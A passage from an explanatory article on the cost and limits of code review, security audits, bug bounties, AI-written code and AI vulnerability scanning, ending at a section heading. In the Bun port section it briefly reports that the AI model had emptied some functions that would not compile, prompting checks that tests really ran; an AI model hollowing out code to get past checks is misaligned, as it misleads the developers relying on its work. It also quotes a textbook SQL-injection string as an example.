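Fully reviewed components had clearly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1.0. In ITK they had more, perhaps because developers changed them more often. The researchers also built statistical models that controlled for a component's size, its earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors. In these models, review coverage was linked to fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but had no significant link in Qt 5.1.0, where the simple comparison favoured review most. Because the two methods found a benefit in different releases, the effect of coverage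 is probably small, or hard to separate from other differences between components.

Discussion predicted defects more consistently. In all three releases that the researchers could test, fully reviewed components had more later defects when more of their changes had received no comments. The researchers estimated that a Qt 5.0.0 component whose authors had approved at least 84 per cent of their own changes would have up to five extra defects. That estimate is on the high side because they rounded every fraction of a predicted defect up to a whole one.

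None of this shows that discussion prevented defects. Teams may comment less on old code that no longer interests them, and such code might have more defects anyway. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), found that reviewers' expertise was also linked to software quality, which fits what Microsoft's developers said about familiar code.

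### Security defects

Reviewers rarely discuss security. Only 5 of the 570 comments at Microsoft were about it, and *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, cites a study that put the share at about 1 per cent in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. One reason is that vulnerable changes are rare. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) identified 413 among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. At that rate, a reviewer who reads four changes a week, the median at Google, would see one about every three years. The true rate must be higher, since some vulnerabilities would have escaped both the reviewers and the researchers.

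Experiments avoid this problem by planting vulnerabilities or using code with known ones. In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. One type was SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the program runs it. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which would add to the work of triage.

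Braz and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2021 with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change had two versions, each with one vulnerability. In one, the program put the employee's ID straight into a database query, so entering `' or '1'='1` as the ID would make the query's condition true for every employee. In the other, the program let employees buy extra days off without checking that the number was positive, so buying minus five days would earn them money.

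The participants did not know at first that the study was about security. After the first review, the researchers told them the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let them look again. Many who had missed it then found it, but 60 of the 146 (41 per cent) never did. Participants found the SQL injection far more easily than the negative number, probably because SQL injection is a textbook example.

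The 59 per cent detection rate is for one well-understood kind of flaw, in a short change, after reviewers were warned that it was there, which ordinary reviewers are not. The experiment also leaves some doubt about how much the warning helped, because no group reread the code without one, and a second reading alone might have exposed some of the flaws.

The same group tested warnings and checklists separately in a 2022 experiment with 150 participants. They reported that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change, did not significantly improve on this. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) is a study of two open-source projects. An article based on it, *Why Your Code Review Process Might Be Missing Its Biggest Security Risks*,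 cites the 2022 experiment as evidence that a checklist helps, but that is true only in comparison with reviewers who had no instructions about security. In the earlier experiments with requirements documents, checklists did not help at all.

Asking reviewers to think about security takes almost no effort, so teams might as well do it. But the experiments lasted only one short session, and every change contained a vulnerability. They did not test whether reviewers would stay attentive after months of the same request, with hundreds of harmless changes between vulnerable ones.

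### Shared knowledge and responsibility

One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that other people could understand, rather than to catch bugs. Review also meant that more than one person would know each part of the code if somebody left. It does seem to spread knowledge, since developers had seen many more files than they had edited, according to the logs. People in their first year at the company typically received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer, so review seems to have been part of their training.

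Review also makes somebody besides the author responsible for a change. Managers at Microsoft valued that nobody could secretly alter how a program worked, and Google's rule about owners means that someone responsible for the code has approved each change. Calculating hours per bug leaves out these benefits, so it understates what a company gets for its 8 per cent.

The same records can make software look safer than it is. A customer who hears that a company reviews every change might assume that somebody searched each one for vulnerabilities, but a reviewer may have checked only that the code was readable and did roughly what the description said. Most changes at Google were merged with one reviewer and no comment except the approval, which is the same whether the reviewer studied the change carefully and found nothing wrong or barely looked at it.

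## Professional security audits, 2014 to 2026

Few code reviewers look for vulnerabilities, so some organisations also pay specialists for a security audit, though usually for too few days to read the whole program closely. Companies tend to keep their audit reports private, so most public ones come from cryptocurrency projects, whose customers want to see them, and from open-source projects. Money for open-source audits became easier to find after 2014, when the Heartbleed flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library let attackers read the memory of many web servers.

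### How an audit runs

The organisers of an audit first decide which parts of the software to leave out. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across large groups of machines, had about 1.5 million lines of code when auditors first examined it in 2019. One of the organisers said in Help Net Security's *Kubernetes security matures* that no budget would have allowed a complete review in one go, so they also paid for work that would make the next audit faster. Kubernetes' *Request for Proposal* (2018) limited bidding to six named firms. The organisers chose two, Trail of Bits and Atredis Partners, and picked six areas for them to concentrate on, including how the system identifies users and stores secrets.

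The auditors then build a threat model, which lists the parts of the system, the data that passes between them, and what an attacker who controls one part could do to the others. In *The Devil in the Details*, Small and Beale list four places where an attack on Kubernetes might start: outside the group of machines, inside a program the attacker has already broken into, in one of the components that manage the group, or on a machine the attacker fully controls.

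*Kubernetes Security Assessment* (Edwards, Czarnota and colleagues, 2019) describes an audit in which four people worked a total of 12 person-weeks over eight weeks. They spent the first week setting up test installations. Two weeks of mostly reading code by hand produced 15 findings, a week of attacking a running system produced 6, and two weeks of combining both methods produced 9. They spent the last two weeks mainly writing up the results. One finding was that Kubernetes wrote login tokens to its logs, where unauthorized people could read them.

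Auditors also use fuzzing, which means running a program on masses of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Trail of Bits did this in 2022 when it audited curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks. *cURL Security Assessment* (López, Michaels and Płatek, 2022) reports that curl's existing fuzz tests never reached the code that reads the Alt-Svc header, which a server uses to offer another way to connect. By default, curl accepts that header only over encrypted connections, and the tests used unencrypted ones. The auditors turned on a setting that lifts the restriction and wrote a new test, which reached over half of that code.

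This work exposed two faults. curl accepted −18,446,744,073,709,543,616 as a port number and turned it into 8000, because the value wraps round at 2⁶⁴. It could also free the same block of memory twice when it used a proxy with certain older protocols. The program might later give that block to two tasks, and an attacker who controlled what one task wrote could corrupt the other's data.

The auditors delivered a draft report in October and a final version in December, which included a re-test of the developers' fixes. The two sides still disagreed about parts of the report. In *The 2022 curl security audit*, curl (2022) complained that the auditors had labelled one issue severe and unresolved, and that this wrongly suggested the developers had left a serious flaw in the code.

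### Lines per day and cost per line

The audit of curl took 380 hours, which agrees with the 9.5 weeks in Trail of Bits' *cURL* (2022), assuming 40-hour weeks. This includes the threat model and a review of curl's tests. The security review took 5.5 weeks.

Neither project published the price of its audit, but cryptocurrency audits from 2019 give rough daily rates. Monero's *RandomX audit* lists quotes for auditing RandomX, the puzzle that computers solve to earn the cryptocurrency Monero. The Swiss firm Kudelski quoted about $18,100, and Kudelski Security's *RandomX Security Audit* records six days of work, or about $3,000 a day. The French firm Quarkslab quoted $52,800 and spent 32 days on its review, or $1,650 a day. The table applies those two rates to the larger audits.

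| Audit | Lines | Auditor-days | Lines per day | Estimated cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, 2019 | 1,500,000 | 60 | 25,000 | $99,000–180,000 | 7–12 cents |
| curl, 2022 | 150,000 | 47.5 | 3,200 | $78,000–143,000 | 52–95 cents |

A rate of 25,000 lines a day is over 3,000 an hour, three times the speed at which SmartBear concluded that a reviewer was probably not looking at the code. The Kubernetes auditors, Edwards and colleagues, wrote that they looked for code that was "obviously wrong" and gave little or no attention to parts outside the chosen areas.

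The curl figure comes to about 395 lines an hour, just inside SmartBear's recommended limit, if the auditors had spent all their time reading. But they reviewed only part of some protocol-specific code, and they did not check the code that connects curl to encryption libraries.

Audits are cheap compared with writing the software. At Ganssle's figure of $20 to $40 per line, curl would cost $3 million to $6 million to write, and the audit would add 1 to 5 per cent. For Kubernetes, the audit would add less than 1 per cent.

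### What OSTIF's money bought

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit founded in 2015, has published more about audit costs than most organizations. It agrees the scope with a project's developers, hires the auditors and manages the work, with money from companies, foundations and governments. Some of its one-off audits have cost $60,000 or $75,000. OSTIF's *Independent Security Audit Impact Report* gives an average cost of $74,000 for ten audits between September 2022 and November 2023, and $6,592 for each bug fixed or tool built. Its yearly review, *2024*, gives lower figures for that year, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports the number of findings instead.

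| Period | Spending | Audits | What is counted | Dollars for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, one programme | $740,000 | 10 | 112 fixes and tools | 6,600 |
| The same | $740,000 | 10 | 19 critical or high-severity flaws | 39,000 |
| 2024 | $1,850,000 | 60, some unfinished | About 500 fixes and tools | 3,700 |
| 2025 | $2,800,000 | 24 published | 231 findings | 12,000 |
| The same | $2,800,000 | 24 published | 16 critical or high-severity flaws | 175,000 |

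The mix and timing of projects affect these figures, so they don't show that audits became cheaper in 2024 and then much more expensive. The 60 audits in 2024 included 25 lightweight reviews of AI projects, which brought the average cost down to about $31,000. In 2025 OSTIF worked on 49 projects, and 25 engagements were still under way the following January, so some of that year's spending may have paid for results not yet published. The cost per serious flaw also depends on how many the auditors happened to find.

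OSTIF compares its $3,700 average with IBM's estimate that a data breach costs $4.88 million. At those figures, a fix pays for itself if it has at least about a 1 in 1,300 chance of preventing a breach. But the average covers minor fixes and test tools as well as fixes for serious flaws, and these differ widely in how likely they are to prevent a breach. Of the 231 findings in 2025, 181 were low-severity or informational.

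OSTIF also gives two figures for the share of the 2025 findings that projects fixed. According to its annual report, they fixed all the serious and medium ones and 80 per cent of the rest, which makes about 84 per cent overall. A summary on its website gives the figure as over 98 per cent.

Hours are easier to compare with the records of other methods. Amir Montazery, OSTIF's managing director, said in a 2026 talk that its audits had taken over 20,000 hours and found over 800 vulnerabilities, or about 25 hours for each. The Kubernetes auditors needed about 14 hours per finding. The curl audit took 27 hours for each of the 14 issues in its report, but 190 for each of the two flaws that the developers accepted as vulnerabilities. Lucent's inspectors needed 1.8 hours per defect, but auditors look for a much rarer kind of defect, often in code that others have already reviewed and tested.

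### When auditors find little

Curl's developers were pleased that so much effort had uncovered only two vulnerabilities, and took it as a sign that they had written much of the code well. They may be right, but curl's history shows how much an audit can miss. The German firm Cure53 audited curl in 2016, and SecurityWeek reported that it found nine security flaws. The developers combined two of them into one and decided that another was an ordinary bug, which leaves about seven.

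Over the next six years, people reported 71 more vulnerabilities in curl, 42 of which were already in the version that Cure53 examined. Cure53 had therefore found at most 7 out of 49, or 14 per cent, of the vulnerabilities in that version, since others may remain undiscovered. This rate is a poor measure of its testers' skill, because they had 20 days and outsiders had six years. It does show how many undiscovered vulnerabilities a reader of the 2016 report should have allowed for.

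If an audit has a 14 per cent chance of finding each of ten vulnerabilities in a program, independently of the others, it will find none about 22 per cent of the time. Its report would then be as clean as one for a program with no vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *Eclipse JKube* (2023) records five weeks of work on a tool for deploying Java programs, which found one low-severity issue and one informational issue. From those numbers alone, a customer cannot tell whether the code had few vulnerabilities or the audit missed them.

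While Trail of Bits was auditing curl in 2022, other people submitted three reports of vulnerabilities that the auditors had not found. As with Lucent's reviewers, the lack of overlap suggests that many flaws remained.

### Repeat audits and cryptocurrency thefts

A project can hire more than one firm to audit the same code, as Monero did with RandomX, which four firms reviewed in 2019. Trail of Bits' *RandomX* (2019) lists three minor issues from two weeks of work, which another cryptocurrency project, Arweave, paid for. Kudelski found nothing that an attacker could exploit. The last review, Quarkslab's *Security audit of Monero RandomX*, found only minor inconsistencies.

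Four firms finding nothing serious is better evidence than one firm doing so, but the reviews were not fully independent because Quarkslab had read the earlier reports. The three audits that Monero paid for cost about $118,000. Trail of Bits also admitted in *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) that its week on the implementation was not enough for the virtual machine, which runs RandomX's randomly generated programs.

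Smart contracts are a harsher test of auditing. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and it holds and moves money without anyone's approval. Anyone can call it, and a theft is usually publicly visible within hours. A list of thefts can't show how often audited contracts fail, because it leaves out the contracts that nobody robbed. Projects that pay for audits may also hold more money, which attracts more thieves. Individual cases are more useful because they show where the audits fell short.

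Some thefts had nothing to do with the code that an auditor would read. In March 2022 thieves stole the private keys that authorised withdrawals from Ronin, a "bridge" that moves funds between blockchains, and took over $600 million even though the contract worked as intended.

In other cases the operators changed a contract after an audit. The operators of Nomad, another bridge, installed an upgrade that accidentally made it accept withdrawal messages without proof that they were genuine. In August 2022 somebody used the flaw to steal funds, and hundreds of people copied the theft, substituting their own addresses. Together they took about $190 million.

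Auditors also miss flaws in code they have read. Euler, a lending service, had paid for audits by several firms before it added a function in 2022 that let users give away part of their deposits. The function did not check whether the user could still cover their loans. Sherlock, a firm that audits and insures contracts, reviewed the function and missed the flaw. In March 2023 an attacker used the flaw to take about $197 million, nearly all of which they later returned. Sherlock accepted a claim for $4.5 million.

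In November 2025 an attacker stole over $100 million from Balancer, an exchange whose contracts several firms had audited over the years, by exploiting a rounding error. The error's effect on one trade was tiny, but the attacker combined many trades in a single transaction. An auditor who noticed the rounding might reasonably have considered it harmless.

### Paying per finding

In a bug bounty, an organisation invites anyone to look for vulnerabilities and pays only for those it accepts. This looks far cheaper than an audit. By December 2022 curl had paid $48,580 in bounties. Even if only half of the 71 vulnerabilities reported since 2016 had earned a reward, the average reward would be under $1,400. The 190 hours that auditors spent on each confirmed vulnerability would cost about $39,000 at Quarkslab's daily rate.

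The gap is wide largely because the bounty figure doesn't count unpaid work. Most people who search curl for flaws find nothing and earn nothing. At about $200 an hour, a $1,400 reward pays for seven hours, so a professional could not make a living by searching code like this systematically. The people who report flaws may be curious, want the credit, or have tools that they can run cheaply on many programs. They choose where to look, so nobody knows which parts of the code they have covered. An audit comes with a list of what the auditors did and did not examine.

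A bounty also encourages people to send doubtful reports, because they lose only the time spent writing if a report is rejected. The project then has to triage these reports, as it would static analysis warnings. Machine-written reports have made the problem much worse, and Montazery said they were overwhelming maintainers.

Cryptocurrency projects offer far larger rewards, because someone who finds a flaw could use it to steal money instead. Wormhole, another bridge, paid $10 million for a single report in 2022. Euler had offered up to $1 million, yet its flaw remained in the code for about eight months before the attacker used it. Some projects run audit contests, in which many researchers examine the same code for a week or more and share a fixed sum. Flaws that few others found earn a larger share. The fixed sum limits the project's costs, and the larger shares reward people for looking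 where others don't, though sorting the entries takes time.

### What the auditors leave behind

Auditors argue that a count of findings undervalues their work, because the threat models and test tools last longer than the list of bugs. The second vulnerability at curl, a use of memory after it had been freed, supports them. A fuzzer that Trail of Bits had left running found it after the firm had finished its work and its report. A fuzz test costs little to rerun on each new version, so it can catch mistakes made after the audit. OSTIF's *curl audit complete* reports that a later audit of curl's support for a newer web protocol produced two informational findings, along with new and improved fuzz tests.

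OSTIF reports a correlation between frequent review and fewer security issues, but it gives no figures. Even if the correlation is real, the reason may be that well-run projects are better at getting audits. A fair test would compare the vulnerabilities later found in similar projects with and without the new tools.

The benefits also depend on people having time to use the auditors' work. The Kubernetes audit produced 241 pages of findings, threat models and advice. A second firm audited a later version, and some of the problems from 2019 were still there, according to Aniszczyk and Lejano (2023).

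## AI-written code and the limits of human review, 2022 to 2026

Audits, inspections and code reviews all need people to read code, and people read it no faster than they did in Fagan's day. But code has become much cheaper to write. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Later tools, called agents, edit whole programs while the programmer watches, or turn a task description into a finished pull request.

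*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now say AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. All three companies measured this themselves and sell the tools, and they may not count AI-written lines in the same way. Anthropic also rates its model Claude as leading 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can approve the result without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

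### One company's attempt to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of the researchers were at Carnegie Mellon or Stanford. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reported the study's finding that human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

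| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed per developer per month | 5,246 | 12,505 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. AI tools probably did not cause all of the increase, because developers chose when to start using them and the early adopters were already more productive. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own earlier months and with colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at the level of use in April 2026. Other methods put the average effect of adopting the tools between 14 and 42 per cent.

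A colleague reading 300 lines an hour would have needed about 17 hours to read everything one developer changed in a month before the mandate, and 42 hours afterwards. Google's developers spent about 14 hours a month on review. At the company with the mandate, spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, had reached $856 per developer per month, or about 7 cents for each changed line, not counting the time developers spent directing the tool. Reading a line once costs about 33 cents, using Ganssle's $200,000 per person-year and a 2,000-hour year.

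Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment doubled.

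Review also became slower. After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

### Review coverage in open source

Results from public projects are less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool received no review or comment from anyone else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, the same share as for human-written ones.

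A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads it could count as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40 per cent of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5 per cent for human-written ones. Agents' work appeared to get either more or less independent review than people's work, depending on whether that developer counted as an independent reviewer. Reading code that one has asked for is still a check, but the reader brings to it any misunderstanding that went into the request.

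Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests from 224 organisations with public AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the share was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted all contributors equally. The share was under 30 per cent for 42 accounts that used automation to merge hundreds of pull requests in a quarter.

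Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of the early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use and to 46 per cent for other changes. Reviewers may have tried as hard as before, since the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. The same number of comments spread over that much code would have lowered the rate to about 35 per cent.

### More code, few more releases

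If people limit how fast software ships, much more code should lead to only slightly more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent wrote about 17 times as many lines and made 180 per cent more commits, which are small recorded changes. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases.

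Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. At zero, extra code could not make up for missing human effort at all. For a single stage in which code x and human effort h carry equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

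If code (x) and human effort (h) both start at 1, output is 1. If code increases 17-fold and human effort stays the same, output rises to about 1.26, where it would stay even with unlimited code. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why increasing code alone soon stops helping.

The results are consistent with a shortage of reviewers, but also with a shortage of people to test software, design it or decide what to build. Line counts may exaggerate the growth in useful code, since AI tools can write more lines than a task needs. The researchers found that more new apps had appeared since mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps had not grown in any of them. Faster review would not increase use if people do not want the apps.

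### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, had 535,496 lines of Zig code by 2026, not counting comments. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and many of Bun's crashes happened because it used memory it had already freed. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most mistakes of that kind. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program into Rust. Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

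Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Keeping up with that speed would have taken 260 people, each reading 300 lines an hour. Sumner merged the result on 14 May 2026, eleven days after starting. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he thinks the work would otherwise have taken three engineers a year.

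One person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 1,800 hours to read the original program. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take nearly 3,400 hours to read, or more than three years at four hours of concentrated reading a day. That reading would cost about $336,000, twice as much as writing the code.

No human read all of the new code. Two other copies of the model reviewed each piece of it, with instructions to find faults. Sumner said he read "a lot" of the code beside the Zig original, without specifying how much, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled without errors, but an AI reviewer caught the mistake.

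The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so worked unchanged on the new program. On Linux it ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that he did not skip or delete any tests. He also confirmed that they were really running, which was sensible because the model had earlier emptied some functions that would not compile.

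The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the initial translation took about two days. The other nine days, about four and a half times as long, went mostly on getting the code to compile, run and pass its tests. Brooks allowed three times as long for testing as for coding. The comparison is loose, since some of the repair was unfinished writing, but producing the code quickly did not remove the long debugging that followed.

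By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. One arose because the model had left a placeholder value of 64 in place of a much larger number. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. Like the fault in Bentley's binary search, this one appeared only on inputs larger than anybody had tested. Other faults came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, Rust removes one kind of assertion (a check that programmers add to catch mistakes) from the finished program. One of those assertions also did necessary work, so the developers' own builds ran correctly but the version given to users skipped that work.

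The team also completed eleven rounds of AI security review after merging, but Sumner does not say how many problems they found. Continuous fuzzing of the code that reads input files led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

Nineteen faults in half a million lines is very few, but the count covers only eight weeks and only the faults people had noticed. Bun had not yet made a numbered release of the Rust version, although Claude Code had been using it since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching his own copy of Claude Code and finding a Bun version number that had not yet been released. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, so users may well have gained overall.

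Unlike most projects, this one could use the old program as a detailed specification, because that program already did what its users wanted. The simple models served a similar purpose for Amazon's ShardStore. The tests had accumulated over years of bug reports, and the Rust compiler provided further checks. A team that asks an AI system for a new product has to work out what the product should do and write the tests before it can check the code this way.

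### Defects in AI-written changes

Less careful review should eventually let more defects through, but He and colleagues found only weak signs of this at the company they studied. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and reverts, which undo earlier changes, became a slightly smaller share of the total. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code. They were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier overall.

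This is reasonable evidence that quality did not collapse, but it does not rule out a slower decline, because code is reverted only after somebody notices a problem, and vulnerabilities can stay hidden for years. Heavy AI use was also associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

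Peer-reviewed studies disagree about whether AI makes code harder to maintain. A 2026 study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, found a short-term gain in speed and a long-term rise in the code's complexity. Another 2026 study, by Popescu and colleagues, found that developers later rewrote more of the code that AI agents had written. Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which developers extended programs that others had written with or without AI, and found no evidence that the AI-assisted programs were harder to extend. The experiment isolates the effect of AI better, but the studies of real projects cover longer periods and include careless use of AI.

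The evidence on security is less reassuring, though it concerns older models. In BaxBench, a peer-reviewed test presented in 2025, Vero and colleagues had models write the server side of small web applications and then attacked the results. On average, the researchers could exploit around half of the programs that worked correctly. They did not give human programmers the same test, so the results don't show whether people would have written safer code.

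Code that passes its tests may still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written patches that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a well-known collection of programming tasks. METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, after adjusting for how often they also rejected human-written patches. This was a research note, not a peer-reviewed paper, and the patches came from models released before 2026. Reviewers' objections would include problems of clarity and structure, which make up most comments in ordinary code review and which tests cannot easily detect.

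Heavy use of AI may also make people worse at reviewing. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. At Microsoft, reviewers became much more useful as they got to know a part of the code. A team that no longer writes its own code would have fewer chances to gain that knowledge.

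### What reviewers report

Researchers can use surveys to ask about understanding, which repository logs cannot measure, but companies with a commercial interest in the results have paid for several of these surveys. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 45 per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, a finding that suits the sponsor. Two thirds said pull requests had grown since they adopted AI tools, which matches the company data.

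In LeadDev's survey, 82 per cent of respondents said their developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. Logs from the company that He and colleagues studied show that a person reviewed 68 per cent of all changes and commented on only 21 per cent. The gap may partly reflect differences between the organisations, but respondents may also have reported what their policy requires rather than what their developers do. Of LeadDev's respondents, 58 per cent said they understood the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, and another 11 per cent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

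New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in use, surveyed technology leaders in the United States. They rated AI-written code above their own staff's work at review but reported more failures once it was running, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. About three in ten organisations had seen new security vulnerabilities in the previous six months. The article gives no comparable figure for earlier years or for human-written code. New Relic also claims that AI-written code causes nearly twice as many serious problems in use as human code reviewed by colleagues, but the article does not explain how the company counted them.

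Few organisations seem able to answer the question from their own records. In the LeadDev survey, 30 per cent tracked how much their developers used AI, and 22 per cent tracked defects that reached customers.

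## AI vulnerability discovery and the human work it creates, 2025 to 2026

AI systems also search existing code for vulnerabilities, which used to require scarce specialists. In 2025 and 2026 they flagged tens of thousands of suspected flaws, much faster than people could confirm them, fix the code and release the fixes.

### How an AI auditing system works

The internet company Cloudflare ran an AI auditing system on more than fifty of its own code repositories and describes the stages in *Project Glasswing* (2026). First, an AI agent reads the code and notes where outside data enters it. The system then creates narrow tasks, each to look for one kind of flaw in one part of the program, and about fifty agents work on them at once. Cloudflare found that a single agent told to search 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps a thousandth of what an attacker might target.

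An agent that suspects a flaw tries to reproduce it. For the overflow in Bentley's binary search, it would write a short program that searches a list of 1.5 billion elements, run it in an isolated directory and see whether it crashes. A second agent with different instructions then tries to disprove the finding. Finally, the system merges duplicate findings, checks whether outside data can reach the flaw, and writes a report.

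These filters matter because a model asked to find bugs will report some even if the code has none. Cloudflare complained that findings hedged with words like "possibly" took time to dismiss. It saw more false positives in languages such as C, where programmers manage memory by hand. A few of the repairs it let the model write fixed the bug but broke something else.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The first large public test of such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help to examine real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities.

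Together, the systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities, over three quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote repairs for 11. Team Atlanta, a group led by Georgia Tech, came first, and Trail of Bits came second.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which would buy roughly 45 minutes of an auditor's time at the rate Quarkslab charged Monero. A task usually meant examining a program or a change to one, so $152 is not the cost of finding one vulnerability. The figure also excludes the cost of building the systems.

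### From 23,019 candidates to 97 patches

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software.

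Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Six outside security firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers. The counts for 22 May come from a chart in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the later counts come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated on 2 November.

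| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

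Most of the 1,596 flaws reported by May went to maintainers without outside review, because the maintainers had asked for them, so they are not a subset of the 1,726 confirmed flaws. Many confirmed flaws had not reached a maintainer. By November the firms had over 4,000 confirmed findings that they had not reported. Some duplicated known bugs, but Anthropic says that it and the firms lacked the capacity to report many others.

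Between the two dates, the firms reviewed about 190 findings a week, while the models added about 640. The number of findings that no firm had reviewed grew from 21,119 to 31,590. At the same pace, the firms would need over three years to review them all, even if the scanning stopped.

### Why so few patches

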